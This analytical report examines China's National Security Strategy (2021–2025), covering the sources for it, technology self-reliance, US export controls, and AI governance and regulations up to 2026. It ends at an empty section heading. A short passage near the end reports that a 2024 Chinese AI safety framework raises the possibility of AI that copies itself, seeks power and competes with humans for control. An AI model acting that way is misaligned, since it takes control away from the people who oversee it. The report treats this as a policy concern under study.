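# China's National Security Strategy (2021–2025) and Its Technology Security Priorities

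## What the strategy is and how it is known

The National Security Strategy (2021–2025) is the Chinese Communist Party's five-year plan to protect its rule, the economy, the country's technology and much else from threats at home and abroad. The Politburo, the group of about two dozen senior leaders that directs the Party between meetings of its Central Committee, reviewed the plan on 18 November 2021 at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. The Party has never published the text. Outsiders know of it from the meeting's readout, a short official summary published by the Xinhua news agency, and from a few later official documents that mention it by name.

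The readout, Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议* ("The Politburo Holds a Meeting"), covers three documents, and only two of its paragraphs deal with the strategy. The rest concerns a regulation on military honours and the 2021 report of the National Science and Technology Advisory Committee, then a two-year-old body that advises the leadership on science policy. Xinhua's English version, which appeared as China Daily's *CPC leadership reviews documents on national security strategy, military honors regulations, sci-tech* (2021), is far shorter. It omits the clauses on technological self-reliance and artificial intelligence, and does not mention AI elsewhere. The newsletter Neican published a full translation, *Politburo meeting* (2021), the day after the meeting.

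### Where the strategy came from

The strategy is based on holistic national security (总体国家安全观), a doctrine that Xi presented on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. The commission, which Xi chairs, is the Party body that coordinates national security work. The Central Committee decided in November 2013 to create it. According to a study guide from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xi argued at the time that China faced pressure from abroad on its sovereignty and development and pressure at home on political security and social stability, and that its existing security institutions were inadequate.

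The doctrine extends national security well beyond military defense and espionage. The State Council Information Office's white paper on the subject, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), lists twenty fields, including food, finance, the deep sea, technology, data and AI, and says the list will change as society develops. Political security, meaning the security of Party rule, the political system and the official ideology, ranks first, and officials are to take it into account when planning how to protect every other field.

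The Politburo adopted the strategy's predecessor, an Outline of the National Security Strategy (国家安全战略纲要), on 23 January 2015. As with the 2021 strategy, the public got only a summary. Xinhua's English report of the meeting, carried by China Daily as *China's leadership warns of national security risks* (2015), covers unprecedented risks, the safety of the people, relations with major powers and neighbours, and the Party's absolute leadership of security work, but does not mention technology. The Diplomat noted in *China's National Security Strategy* (2015) that Chinese media offered no detail on the Outline.

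The 2021 strategy is more visibly tied to economic planning than the Outline was. It covers the same years as the 14th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for economic and social development, whereas the Outline had no end date in its title. In October 2020, a plenum (a full meeting) of the Central Committee had included coordinating development and security in the plan's guiding principles. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that the strategy enabled China to plan national security and economic development at the same time and pursue them together.

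Two months after the plenum, in December 2020, Xi gave the Politburo ten requirements for security work. The notes to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrate Development and Security, Consolidate a Protective Barrier Around the State*, an official article in English translation, set them out:

- uphold the Party centre's absolute leadership over security work
- follow the holistic doctrine
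- treat the people's security as the purpose of the work
- integrate development and security
- put political security first
- respond to both traditional and non-traditional threats
- prevent and manage risks early
- promote global security
- modernise the security system
- strengthen the corps of security officials

Nearly everything under the ten headings reappeared eleven months later in the Politburo's November 2021 readout, some of it in almost the same words. Much of the readout was therefore settled doctrine and does not show what was particular to the strategy. The readout's demands on borders, technological self-reliance and AI have no counterpart among the ten headings.

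### What the readout contains

The readout begins with a general demand that officials adopt the holistic doctrine and speed up work on a "new security pattern" (新安全格局). Five principles follow:

1. The Party keeps absolute leadership of security work, and unites political security, the people's security and the supremacy of the national interest.
2. China defends its sovereignty and territory and keeps order in its frontier regions, on its borders and in its neighbourhood.
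3. Development must be secure, with a "dynamic balance" between high-quality development and a high level of security.
4. Security work is a 总体战, literally a "total war", which here means handling traditional threats together with non-traditional ones such as epidemics and terrorism.
5. China follows a path of peaceful development and brings its own security into harmony with that of other countries.

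Officials must put political security first and coordinate work across priority fields, regions and directions. The readout lists five priority fields: political security, economic security, social security, technology security (科技安全) and emerging-domain security (新型领域安全). Technology security covers China's scientific and technological capacity, its dependence on foreign technology and the risks of new technology. Emerging-domain security covers the new fields that technology opens, such as cyberspace, data, biotechnology and AI. The list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so the Politburo did not present it as complete.

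The Chinese text clearly separates technology security from the fifth field, but English versions have translated the fifth field poorly or omitted it. Xinhua's own version combines the two as "sci-tech, and other emerging areas", which makes technology one of the emerging areas. Neican translates the fifth field as "non-traditional security", a broader term that the Chinese text uses elsewhere, in the fourth principle. The quotation in Mai's South China Morning Post report, *China’s Communist Party targets big risks in countdown to congress*, ends at technology security and omits the fifth field.

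Xinhua printed the tasks without labels, so the field given for each task in the table below is inferred from the tasks' wording and order. The inference is fairly safe for the first five rows.

| Field | What the Politburo called for |
|---|---|
| Political security | Protect state power, the political system and the official ideology; guard against and strike at infiltration, subversion and sabotage |
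| Economic security | Make industry more resistant to shocks; prevent systemic financial risk; secure food, energy, minerals and important infrastructure; protect overseas interests |
| Technology security | Strengthen self-reliance (科技自立自强) as a strategic support for national security and development |
| Social security | Reduce social conflicts at their source; prevent serious industrial accidents; make food and medicines safer |
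| Emerging-domain security | Continue Covid-19 control; improve governance faster in biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security |
| External environment | Make no concessions on core interests or national dignity; cooperate with other countries on security and maintain global strategic stability |

The readout gives technology one sentence, the shortest of the six. That sentence comes before the one on social stability, although the list of fields puts social stability before technology. AI is the last of four areas in a sentence that starts with the pandemic. The order of items in Party documents is meaningful when the Party says it is, as it does for political security. Nothing in the readout gives the other positions similar weight.

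The Politburo's last demands concern the security apparatus. It called for improving the apparatus's capabilities across the board, with more attention to coordination and efficiency, law-based thinking, the use of technology (科技赋能, "technological empowerment"), and grassroots work. Technology is treated here as a tool of the security services, whereas the earlier demands treated it as something to protect and develop. The Politburo also called for a strong corps of security officials under firm political direction, and for public education in security awareness.

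Neican's short commentary on the translation concluded that regime security was still Beijing's top security priority and that the emphasis on holistic security was not new. The comparison with the ten requirements supports both points.

### Reviewed, adopted or passed

Whether the Politburo approved the strategy that day is less clear than most accounts suggest. The Chinese headline and opening sentence use the verb 审议 (to review or deliberate on) without adding 通过 ("adopted"), and Xinhua's English version also uses "to review". Mai correctly reports that the Politburo gave no details of the strategy, but the Chinese wording does not support Mai's statement that it "passed" the strategy.

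The wording for 2015 was different. The study guide from the Chinese Academy of Sciences says the Politburo "reviewed and adopted" (审议通过) the Outline, and Xinhua's English report, carried by China Daily in 2015, also uses "adopted". The difference suggests that the 2021 document may still have been unfinished when the meeting ended.

A more mundane explanation is at least as likely. The 2021 readout uses a single verb for all three documents on the agenda, one of which was an advisory report that leaders would discuss but have little reason to adopt. The readout may simply use a verb that fits all three. On its own, the missing 通过 is weak evidence that anyone sent the strategy back for more work.

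Later official texts largely settle whether a completed strategy existed. Chen wrote in 2024 that China had "issued" (出台) the strategy. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025, official English edition) uses the same verb, "formulated" (制定), for both the Outline and the strategy. Since the Politburo had adopted the Outline ten years earlier, the shared verb indicates that the strategy was also finished.

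Neither text gives a date of approval or names the body that approved the strategy. The record shows only that the Politburo reviewed it on 18 November 2021 and that the authorities had completed and issued it by 2024. Although it was issued, its text has never been made public.

### The 2025 white paper

The State Council Information Office, the government's publicity arm, released the white paper on 12 May 2025, in the strategy's final year. It was China's first white paper on national security, as Cui (2025) reported in *Key role of national security stressed* for China Daily. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto, 2025), a commentary from Japan's defence research institute, calls it the first such document China has made public.

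The document is long but contains very little about the strategy. The name appears in the sixth and last chapter, in a passage on what China has built since Xi took power: the commission, a body of security laws, the Outline and the strategy, further "strategies and policies in key fields", and a system for monitoring risks. The passage doesn't describe the strategy's contents. If the leadership has set detailed goals for technology security, they could be in one of the documents for particular fields rather than in the strategy.

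The same chapter lists the readout's four points of emphasis (coordination, law, technology, grassroots work) in the same order. This shows that the official wording has been stable over four years, but not that the white paper reproduces parts of the strategy, since Party writers reuse such formulas across documents.

The white paper is also a piece of public diplomacy. *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* (Hope, 2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes it as aimed at both domestic and international audiences. The State Council Information Office's Chinese text includes, in its passage on domestic risks, the admission that other countries still control some of the key technologies China needs (一些关键核心技术仍受制于人). The English edition omits this, so the Chinese version is the better source on technology.

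### How much weight each source can bear

The readout comes first among the sources because it is the only official text that reports what the leaders said when they had the strategy in front of them. However, its main sentences report what "the meeting" pointed out (会议指出) or stressed (会议强调), so it records the Politburo's remarks that day. That the strategy itself has the same priorities is only an inference, though a reasonable one.

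A readout like this is good evidence of which fields the leadership named, which it put first, and which phrases officials should repeat. It does not show how the Party means to act on these priorities. The two paragraphs on the strategy contain no target, budget or deadline beyond the years in the title, and they assign no duty to any ministry. A claim that the strategy sets a goal for chip production or gives an agency charge of AI risks would need another source.

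The white paper's mention ranks second. It establishes little more than that the authorities completed the strategy. Related official texts, such as Chen's article, the ten requirements and the five-year plan, rank third. They explain the strategy's vocabulary and purpose, but they were written for other occasions, so a policy in one of them may not be in the strategy. Outside analysts rank last. They can add context and comparison, but they have had only the same two paragraphs as evidence of the strategy's contents.

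## Technology security and self-reliance

Technology has three roles in the November 2021 readout: a field to protect (technology security), a support for security and development in general (self-reliance), and a tool of the security services (technological empowerment). A policy can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. For example, a police database makes the security services more capable but does not reduce China's dependence on foreign chips.

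The readout gives no example of technological empowerment. The Chinese government's 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要*) contains a likely one, an instruction to build a big-data platform for the police (公安大数据智能化平台).

In the readout's sentence on the economy, the Politburo also called for making industry more resilient and better able to withstand shocks (增强产业韧性和抗冲击能力). Shen, in *US-China tech war*, a November 2021 report for the South China Morning Post, placed the meeting in the context of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing but noted that the demand came without a specific case. The readout does not name the United States. Resilience is a wider aim than self-reliance, since a second foreign supplier makes a factory more resilient without making China more self-reliant. In the five-year plan, the Chinese government wanted to keep key links of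 industrial chains inside China, but also to diversify supply and hold spare capacity for making emergency goods.

### The self-reliance clause

The readout's one sentence on self-reliance requires officials to strengthen the role of technological self-reliance as a strategic support for national security and development (强化科技自立自强作为国家安全和发展的战略支撑作用). The term 自立自强 literally means standing on one's own feet and making oneself strong. Neican translated it as "self-sufficiency and self-empowerment", and Shen also wrote of self-sufficiency. "Self-reliance" is the safer translation because "self-sufficiency" can imply that China must make everything at home, which the Chinese term does not.

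The Central Committee's plenum had used a very similar sentence a year earlier, in October 2020, and the government copied that sentence into the 14th Five-Year Plan.

| Text | Wording | What self-reliance supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plenum communiqué, October 2020 | 把科技自立自强作为国家发展的战略支撑 | National development |
| 14th Five-Year Plan, March 2021 | The same | National development |
| Politburo readout, November 2021 | 强化科技自立自强作为国家安全和发展的战略支撑作用 | National security and development |

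Xinhua's Chinese text of the communiqué mentions only development in this clause. English versions of the older wording translate 战略支撑 differently. Xinhua's *China to pursue innovation-driven development* (2020) uses "strategic underpinning", while Zhang's *Planners envision innovation as key in science, technology development* (2020) uses "strategic pillar". Both attach the term to national development.

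The Politburo therefore added one substantive word, 安全 (security). It also changed the verb. Under the earlier texts, officials were to treat self-reliance as a support, whereas under the readout they are to strengthen a role it already has.

Adding "security" to the slogan is good evidence that the leadership now described self-reliance as a security matter, but weak evidence that policy changed that month. The Chinese government had already connected technology with security elsewhere in the five-year plan. It called for science programmes in core fields that bear on national security and development, and the plan's chapter on economic security lists major technologies among those things that must be "secure and controllable" (安全可控). The meeting was also about security, which was an obvious reason to add the word to a familiar slogan.

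### What technology security covers

The readout mentions technology security but does not define it. The office of the Central National Security Commission published a much fuller account on 14 April 2022, five months after the meeting, in a study outline on holistic national security (总体国家安全观学习纲要). The Center for Strategic Translation translated the outline's section on technology security into English as *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025).

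The section opens by repeating the readout's sentence on self-reliance word for word. This confirms that self-reliance is the task that goes with technology security, which the readout only implies. The commission's own office chose the version containing "security" for teaching officials, so the word was not included by mistake.

The office gave no one-sentence definition. It set out a series of tasks instead:

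- raise China's capacity for original research and train most of the necessary specialists at home
- gain control of "key core technologies" (关键核心技术) that foreigners now supply
- take the lead in new fields, and develop unique capabilities so that no enemy can spring a technological surprise
- control the transfer abroad of intellectual property that affects national security
- keep the risks of new technologies, AI among them, within bounds

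These tasks imply that, in the official view, China has technology security when it can develop the technologies it needs, foreign governments cannot cut off its access to them, sensitive knowledge does not leak, and the state can contain any harm from new inventions. Most of this section covers the first two conditions.

Technology's rank among the security fields is harder to establish. In the 14th Five-Year Plan, political security is the "root" of national security and economic security its "foundation", while technology shares a lower tier, the "guarantees" (保障), with military, cultural and social security. Eight months later, the Politburo's list of priority fields included technology and social security but not military or cultural security. This is only weak evidence that technology had been promoted, because the list is explicitly incomplete and the leadership is very unlikely to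 have stopped caring about military security.

### The dependence behind the policy

Chinese officials call the technologies that worry them most 卡脖子 ("gripping the throat") technologies, usually rendered in English as "chokepoint" technologies. The study outline's list is broader than the Western debate about semiconductors suggests: it covers oil and gas, basic raw materials, high-end chips, industrial software, crop seeds, scientific instruments and chemical preparations. Industrial software includes the programs engineers use to design products and run factories. If a foreign supplier withdraws its licence, even a country with plenty of engineers can be left unable to do this work.

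China's worry about relying on foreign technology predates the American restrictions. In a 2006 plan, the State Council warned that "real core technologies cannot be bought", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary. The government then still expected Chinese firms to learn by integrating with the world economy. In 2016 the State Council admitted that others controlled certain key core technologies, and it listed high-end chips and chipmaking equipment among the fields in which China should build up its own research and industry by 2020.

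US export controls then turned a general fear into a series of actual losses. The main steps by the US Commerce Department on either side of the Politburo meeting were these:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Puts the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology |
| 15 May 2020 | Extends the restriction to chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software |
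| 18 December 2020 | Adds SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List |
| *18 November 2021* | *The Politburo reviews the National Security Strategy* |
| 7 October 2022 | Restricts sales to China as a whole of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make advanced chips |
| 17 October 2023 | Tightens the 2022 rules and covers more chips |
| 2 December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking tools, and lists 140 more entities |

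The self-reliance clause cannot have been a response to the China-wide restrictions on advanced chips, which came almost eleven months after the Politburo met. At the time of the meeting, the best-known chip restrictions applied to particular companies. The study outline also predates the China-wide restrictions, although it already refers to "blockades and suppression" (封锁打压), again without naming the United States.

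They wrote that innovation must take place in an open environment, and that the harder foreigners press, the more important it is for China not to shut itself off. The five-year plan likewise promises more international research projects and easier entry for foreign scientists. This is in some tension with the aim of making critical technologies at home, but the two are compatible if China treats foreign cooperation as useful while trying not to depend on it.

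The outline acknowledges that China's capacity for original innovation "is still not strong" (还不强). The English translation describes these capabilities as starting from a weak point, which turns a present weakness into a past one.

### How the state organises the work

The main instrument is the "new whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制), under which the state pools laboratories, companies and money to solve problems it has chosen. The commission's office said this pooling was necessary because different bodies were paying for the same work, research teams were scattered, and institutions had no clear division of labour. It attributed many of China's past achievements to the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources.

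The system is "new" because of the place it gives to markets. The office wanted the state to organise major projects while the market kept its "decisive role" in allocating resources. It did not explain which should prevail when officials favour a technology that investors consider hopeless.

The 14th Five-Year Plan describes in more detail how the Chinese government organises research. National laboratories (国家实验室) lead research in fields including quantum information, microelectronics, AI, biomedicine and energy. Below them, the government reorganises the existing state key laboratories. It picks research teams partly through 揭榜挂帅, in which it publishes a problem and gives the job to whoever shows they can solve it, and partly through 赛马 ("horse racing"), in which several teams compete on the same task. A chief engineer is responsible for the technical choices. Companies get tax relief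 for research, and public procurement helps create a market for the results.

The plan called for total spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 percent a year, with more than 8 percent of it going to basic research. The study outline justified basic research on practical grounds, arguing that engineers cannot replace a chokepoint technology without understanding the science behind it.

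Xi returned to the subject in 2022, when he chaired a meeting of the Party's central reform commission. The first item in Xinhua's headline was improving the whole-of-nation system for key core technologies, so the system was still being developed well after the Politburo had reviewed the strategy.

It is doubtful that the money goes to the worst chokepoints. The Center for Strategic Translation cites economists who studied official lists of funded projects and found that spending was concentrated in sectors where Chinese firms already had an advantage or could expect one soon. That may be a sensible way to win markets, but it does less for the technologies in which China is furthest behind, which are the ones a foreign government would choose to withhold.

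Official texts also call for two easily confused kinds of risk monitoring. The study outline calls for an early-warning and monitoring system for technology security (科技安全预警监测体系), in a passage about the dangers of new technologies such as gene editing and self-driving vehicles. The five-year plan calls for "technology-economic security assessments" (技术经济安全评估) in a passage about supply chains. These assessments would cover questions such as what would happen if a foreign toolmaker stopped deliveries.

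The Politburo dealt with science policy a second time on 18 November 2021, when it reviewed the National Science and Technology Advisory Committee's annual report. According to Xinhua, the committee had advised the leadership on research planning, the pandemic, scientific talent and carbon emissions. The Politburo asked it to study the national science strategy, an innovation path suited to China's conditions, and how to distribute the country's research forces better. The last request matches the complaint about scattered teams. But Xinhua's paragraph on the report mentions neither security nor self-reliance and includes none of the report's findings, so it gives no basis for treating the report as a technical annex to the security strategy.

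### How the period ended

In its May 2025 white paper, the Chinese government (2025) claimed progress on chokepoint technologies, but the Chinese text made almost the same admission of continued dependence as the State Council had in 2016. The preface declared that China "upholds independence and self-reliance" and meets security challenges with its own strength, but this refers to self-reliance in the broad political sense and has little to do with technology.

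The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, published in its gazette, is similarly positive about the previous five years. The plan reports that China mastered a number of major core technologies, which that passage does not name, and that research spending reached 2.8 percent of GDP. Research spending grew by 9.1 percent in 2025, well above the 7 percent target. These figures measure China's effort but not how many of its advanced chips it can now produce.

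None of the new plan's twenty headline indicators measures self-sufficiency in chips or dependence on foreign technology. The two listed under "security", both binding, are for the capacity to produce about 725 million tonnes of grain a year and energy equal to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal. Self-sufficiency in chips is harder to measure than grain capacity, because a national percentage would depend on whether it was based on value or volume and whether it included the memory chips that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make in their Chinese factories. Even so, the government has accepted a public test of its success in food and energy but not in semiconductors.

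Self-reliance is more prominent in the 15th plan than in the 14th. In the 14th, it appeared in a clause at the start of the part on innovation, and none of the six main goals was devoted to it. It is now in the title of a part, and a large increase in self-reliance is one of seven main goals. The opening of that part does not include the "strategic support" formula, with or without the word "security". Planners now present self-reliance as a way to create "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology.

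Much of the system stays the same. National laboratories still lead, teams still compete to solve published problems, research spending must again grow by more than 7 percent a year, and the government still promises scientific openness. But the numerical target for basic research is gone, and its share of research spending must now only "rise markedly".

The language on chokepoints is much more urgent. The government promises "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" (决定性突破) in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The 14th plan had listed major breakthroughs in core technologies among its goals for 2035. For chips, the new plan calls for refining older manufacturing processes, expanding the capacity for advanced ones, and developing the equipment, materials and parts that both need. Developing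 these inputs matters most under export controls, because a chip factory that cannot replace its foreign tools depends on what its suppliers' governments allow.

Other additions suggest that planners expect the pressure to last. They want backups for key industries (关键产业备份), a national list of critical and emerging technologies, and a standing mechanism to assess and respond to supply-chain risks. The national security chapter repeats the call for technological empowerment and adds one for a "struggle" against foreign sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" (长臂管辖), Beijing's name for applying one country's laws to companies in another. American rules on foreign-made chips are a prime example.

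## Artificial intelligence as a security field

In November 2021, the Politburo made only one demand concerning AI, which was to improve "governance capabilities" (治理能力) faster. It made the same demand for biosecurity, cybersecurity and data security. The demand appears in the sentence on the pandemic, two sentences after the separate clause on self-reliance.

The readout presents AI as a risk for the state to govern. Xinhua's two paragraphs on the strategy contain no call to build better AI, although the 14th Five-Year Plan shows that the leadership wanted that too.

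AI was the least covered by law of the four areas. The Cybersecurity Law had been in force since June 2017, the Biosecurity Law since April 2021 and the Data Security Law since September 2021. For AI, China had plans, ethical norms and draft rules on algorithms, but no statute.

In its 2017 development plan for AI, the State Council told officials to set up a "regulatory and assessment system" for AI security (人工智能安全监管和评估体系), and it wanted China to be able to assess and control AI risks by 2025. In 2021, the Politburo brought the subject into a discussion of national security.

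### Two translation problems

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" (protection from accidents and faults) and "security" (protection from enemies). A medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice and a foreign spy who steals a model are both problems of 人工智能安全 (AI safety or security). Chinese officials don't have to specify which they mean, but translators have to choose. The official English version of the Party's July 2024 reform decision translates the term as "safety", while the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper translates the same term as "AI safety and security". The word "safety" in a translation is therefore not enough to show that Beijing had adopted Western concerns about uncontrollable AI, although a reader who has only the English could easily take it that way.

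The other term that is difficult to translate is 新型领域安全. The white paper supports the literal reading, "emerging-domain security", because it uses a near-synonym, 新兴领域, and traces these fields to technological innovation and its applications. Neican's translation, "non-traditional security", is understandable because the sentence that matches this field starts by mentioning an epidemic.

The number of emerging security fields is not fixed. The white paper's section on them covers cybersecurity, data, AI and biosecurity, as the 2021 sentence did, but it also includes nuclear safety, which is not new. Another passage lists outer space, the deep ocean, the polar regions and cyberspace as new domains. "Emerging" seems to be a convenient heading rather than a strictly defined category.

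### What the leadership said from 2022 to 2025

Official lists of security fields did not regularly include AI at first. In October 2022, Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress named ten areas in which China should build stronger security systems. These included data, biology and space but not AI, although the list was open-ended.

Interest in AI rose after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At its economic meeting on 28 April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI (通用人工智能) and preventing its risks.

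The Central National Security Commission took up the subject on 30 May 2023. Its main concern, as the title of Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) suggests, was the security apparatus as a whole. Near the end of the Chinese readout from Xinhua is a list of five tasks:

- safeguard political security
- raise the level of security governance for networks, data and AI (提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平)
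- build a system to monitor national security risks and give early warning
- strengthen the legal basis of security work
- improve national security education

AI was no longer linked to the pandemic, as it had been in 2021, and now came directly after political security. The Commission also adopted a document on the early-warning system, but it is unclear from the readout whether that system covers AI.

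Foreign coverage gave the clause more prominence than the Chinese text does. Newsday's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023), an Associated Press story, put AI in the headline. It also quoted Xinhua's English wording, "internet data and artificial intelligence", which merges cybersecurity and data security. The Chinese phrase has no punctuation between "network" and "data", but the Politburo had listed the two fields separately in 2021, and the 2025 white paper also lists them separately.

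Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for foreign leaders in Beijing. It was more specific about the technology than any of the domestic statements and called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

The Central Committee's reform decision of July 2024 was the first of these domestic texts to call for a regulatory system, instructing officials to establish an "AI security regulatory system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The instruction appears in the decision's part on national security, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers disasters, food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A regulatory system requires rules and someone to enforce them, whereas an agency could meet the earlier demands for better "capabilities" or a higher "level" of governance by working harder at what it already did.

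On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Xinhua, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities but also risks that China had never encountered. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules, and to build a system for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. His speech was the most practical of the statements up to that point, since planning for emergencies means expecting that some failures will happen.

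The 2025 white paper followed seventeen days later. It calls AI, quantum technology and biotechnology "double-edged" and says they pose "a host of unpredictable risks and challenges" that could even reshape the international security landscape. The passage makes the broadest official claim about the stakes but gives no example of such a risk.

The white paper's other main passage on AI describes institutions. According to the English edition, China "has established" a regulatory and assessment system for AI. The Chinese verb, 构建 (to build), has no tense and could equally describe work in progress. The system has almost the same name as the one the State Council ordered in 2017, and China was to be able to assess and control AI risks by 2025. The government had an obvious reason to report success, and the white paper gives no details that would let a reader check the claim. It does acknowledge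 that security governance in emerging fields was out of balance with technical progress.

### The binding rules

Government agencies wrote enforceable rules throughout this period. The leading one was the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose AI rules reflect its history. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the agency answers to both the Party and the government. It started with online content and censorship and later gained powers over cybersecurity, data security and privacy.

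| Measure | Draft published | Final text dated | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media, including deepfakes) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
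| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

Only the rules on algorithms were in draft before the Politburo reviewed the strategy. The Cyberspace Administration had approved them internally on 16 November 2021, two days before the review. The generative AI measures were already in draft when the Commission met in May 2023.

The rules apply mainly to services that reach the public. Providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion must file details with the regulator, and the 2023 measures extended this duty to generative AI. The 2023 measures do not cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they place few limits on even a powerful model while its developer uses it only internally.

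The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law has a higher legal rank than the regulator's rules but is less demanding. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security regulation. It also encourages the use of AI to protect networks. The article places no specific duty on companies, so their detailed obligations remain in the regulator's rules.

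### AI policy in 2026

At the Politburo's first study session of 2026, held in January on future industries, Xi called for effective ways to regulate these industries and prevent risks, so that the state could both give them room to grow (放得活) and manage them well (管得好). Planners count "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines, among the future industries, but Xi's remark was not specifically about AI. The 15th Five-Year Plan uses the same two phrases to describe the economic order in general.

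That plan contains the fullest list of AI measures in any of these texts. It calls for improving the laws and regulations on AI, wording that would fit either one comprehensive AI law or more separate rules. It also calls for strengthening three existing tools: algorithm filing, transparency requirements and security assessments. Other clauses cover who owns AI-generated works and how responsibility is divided among developers, operators and users.

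The main addition is a risk management system for the "whole life cycle" of AI (人工智能全生命周期风险管理制度), with monitoring, warning and emergency response. These three elements come almost unchanged from Xi's speech of April 2025. If regulators take "whole life cycle" literally, the system would cover development as well as public release, closing the gap in the 2023 measures. The plan doesn't name a responsible agency or set a deadline. The call to establish such a system suggests that the one described in the white paper a year earlier was incomplete.

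All of this is in the plan's part on "Digital China", which is about economic development. The chapter on the national security system mentions capabilities in emerging fields but never AI, and the plan's listed security projects are items such as grain stores, oil reserves and disaster monitoring. AI has a larger role as an instrument of security. Planners want to use it for early warning, command decisions, managing public order and policing cyberspace. In the part on defence, they call for unmanned intelligent forces and the means to counter them.

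On 30 July 2026, the Politburo similarly placed its call to improve the AI governance system (完善人工智能治理体系) in a paragraph on domestic demand and modern industry, directly after calls to spread AI through the economy and develop an "intelligent economy". The paragraph on security in Xinhua's readout covers housing, debt, banks, capital markets, accidents and floods. The Politburo also scheduled a Central Committee plenum for October 2026, with Party discipline as the main policy subject.

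In 2021 the leadership mentioned only the risk of AI, but by 2026 it was discussing AI governance mostly as a condition for using AI widely. This change does not show that AI had ceased to be a security matter, because the discussions took place at economic meetings, where an economic emphasis is expected.

### Which risks the texts mean

The wording on control of information is the most detailed, and nearly all of it is in the binding rules. The duties to file algorithms and undergo security assessments apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power. The July 2024 decision has a separate clause on managing generative AI, which appears under internet governance in the part on culture. The Politburo returned to online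 content on 28 November 2025 in a study session on what Xinhua called long-term mechanisms for cyberspace governance. The AI clauses of 2021 and May 2023 do not mention content. The 2023 clause places AI directly after political security, which may suggest a link between the two but does not establish one.

Data leaks are harder to assign to AI security because the Politburo listed data security as a separate field in 2021, but the two fields overlap in practice. The 2023 measures require providers to protect what users type into their systems, and the 15th Five-Year Plan promises action against leaks of private information. The white paper describes six mechanisms under the Data Security Law, including export controls on data and countermeasures against other countries. In his April 2025 speech, however, Xi treated data as a resource to develop and share, and Xinhua's account of the speech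 contains no warning about leaks.

When officials discuss AI misuse, they usually mean deception and fraud. The deep synthesis rules ban fake news, and the new plan names deepfakes and data abuse. None of the AI clauses from the leadership's meetings mentions a criminal or terrorist using AI to attack a network or make a weapon. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, does address such misuse, but it is non-binding. It warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

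The AI clause of 2021 does not mention dependence on foreign systems, although the policy of self-reliance addresses it. The 2023 measures encourage companies to use "secure and trustworthy" chips and software, and in April 2025 Xi linked AI to self-reliance by calling for AI hardware and software that are "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). In the same speech, he used "controllable" in a second sense when he called for AI itself to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The first phrase concerns the danger that a foreign government cuts off supplies, and the second concerns the danger that the technology does something its operators did not intend.

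That second phrase is the closest the leadership's domestic statements come to mentioning loss of human control, but it could also describe an ordinary malfunction. Lower-ranking documents and those written for foreign audiences are clearer. In September 2021, two months before the Politburo meeting, a government expert committee issued ethical norms that included a sentence about keeping AI under human control, which the Global AI Governance Initiative later repeated. The 2024 framework goes further and raises the possibility of AI that copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control.

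The white paper's section on emerging fields repeats the Initiative's formula of "agile governance", tiered management and rapid response, but omits the nearby wording on human control. The binding rules on algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI have no provision on human control either. The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages work on AI agents and calls for research into paths to general-purpose AI. It also funds research on explainable algorithms and AI security technology, which could help people keep control of such systems, but its chapter on regulation does not list loss of control among the risks.

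## What outside analysts inferred

Foreign analysts disagree about how China's security planners see AI. Some describe it as a technology that China wants to master, some as a threat to Party rule, and some as a hazard that the state is learning to regulate. Much of the disagreement arises because the analysts studied different texts. Few wrote about the National Security Strategy (2021–2025) itself, and those who did said little about AI.

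### Analysts who discussed the strategy

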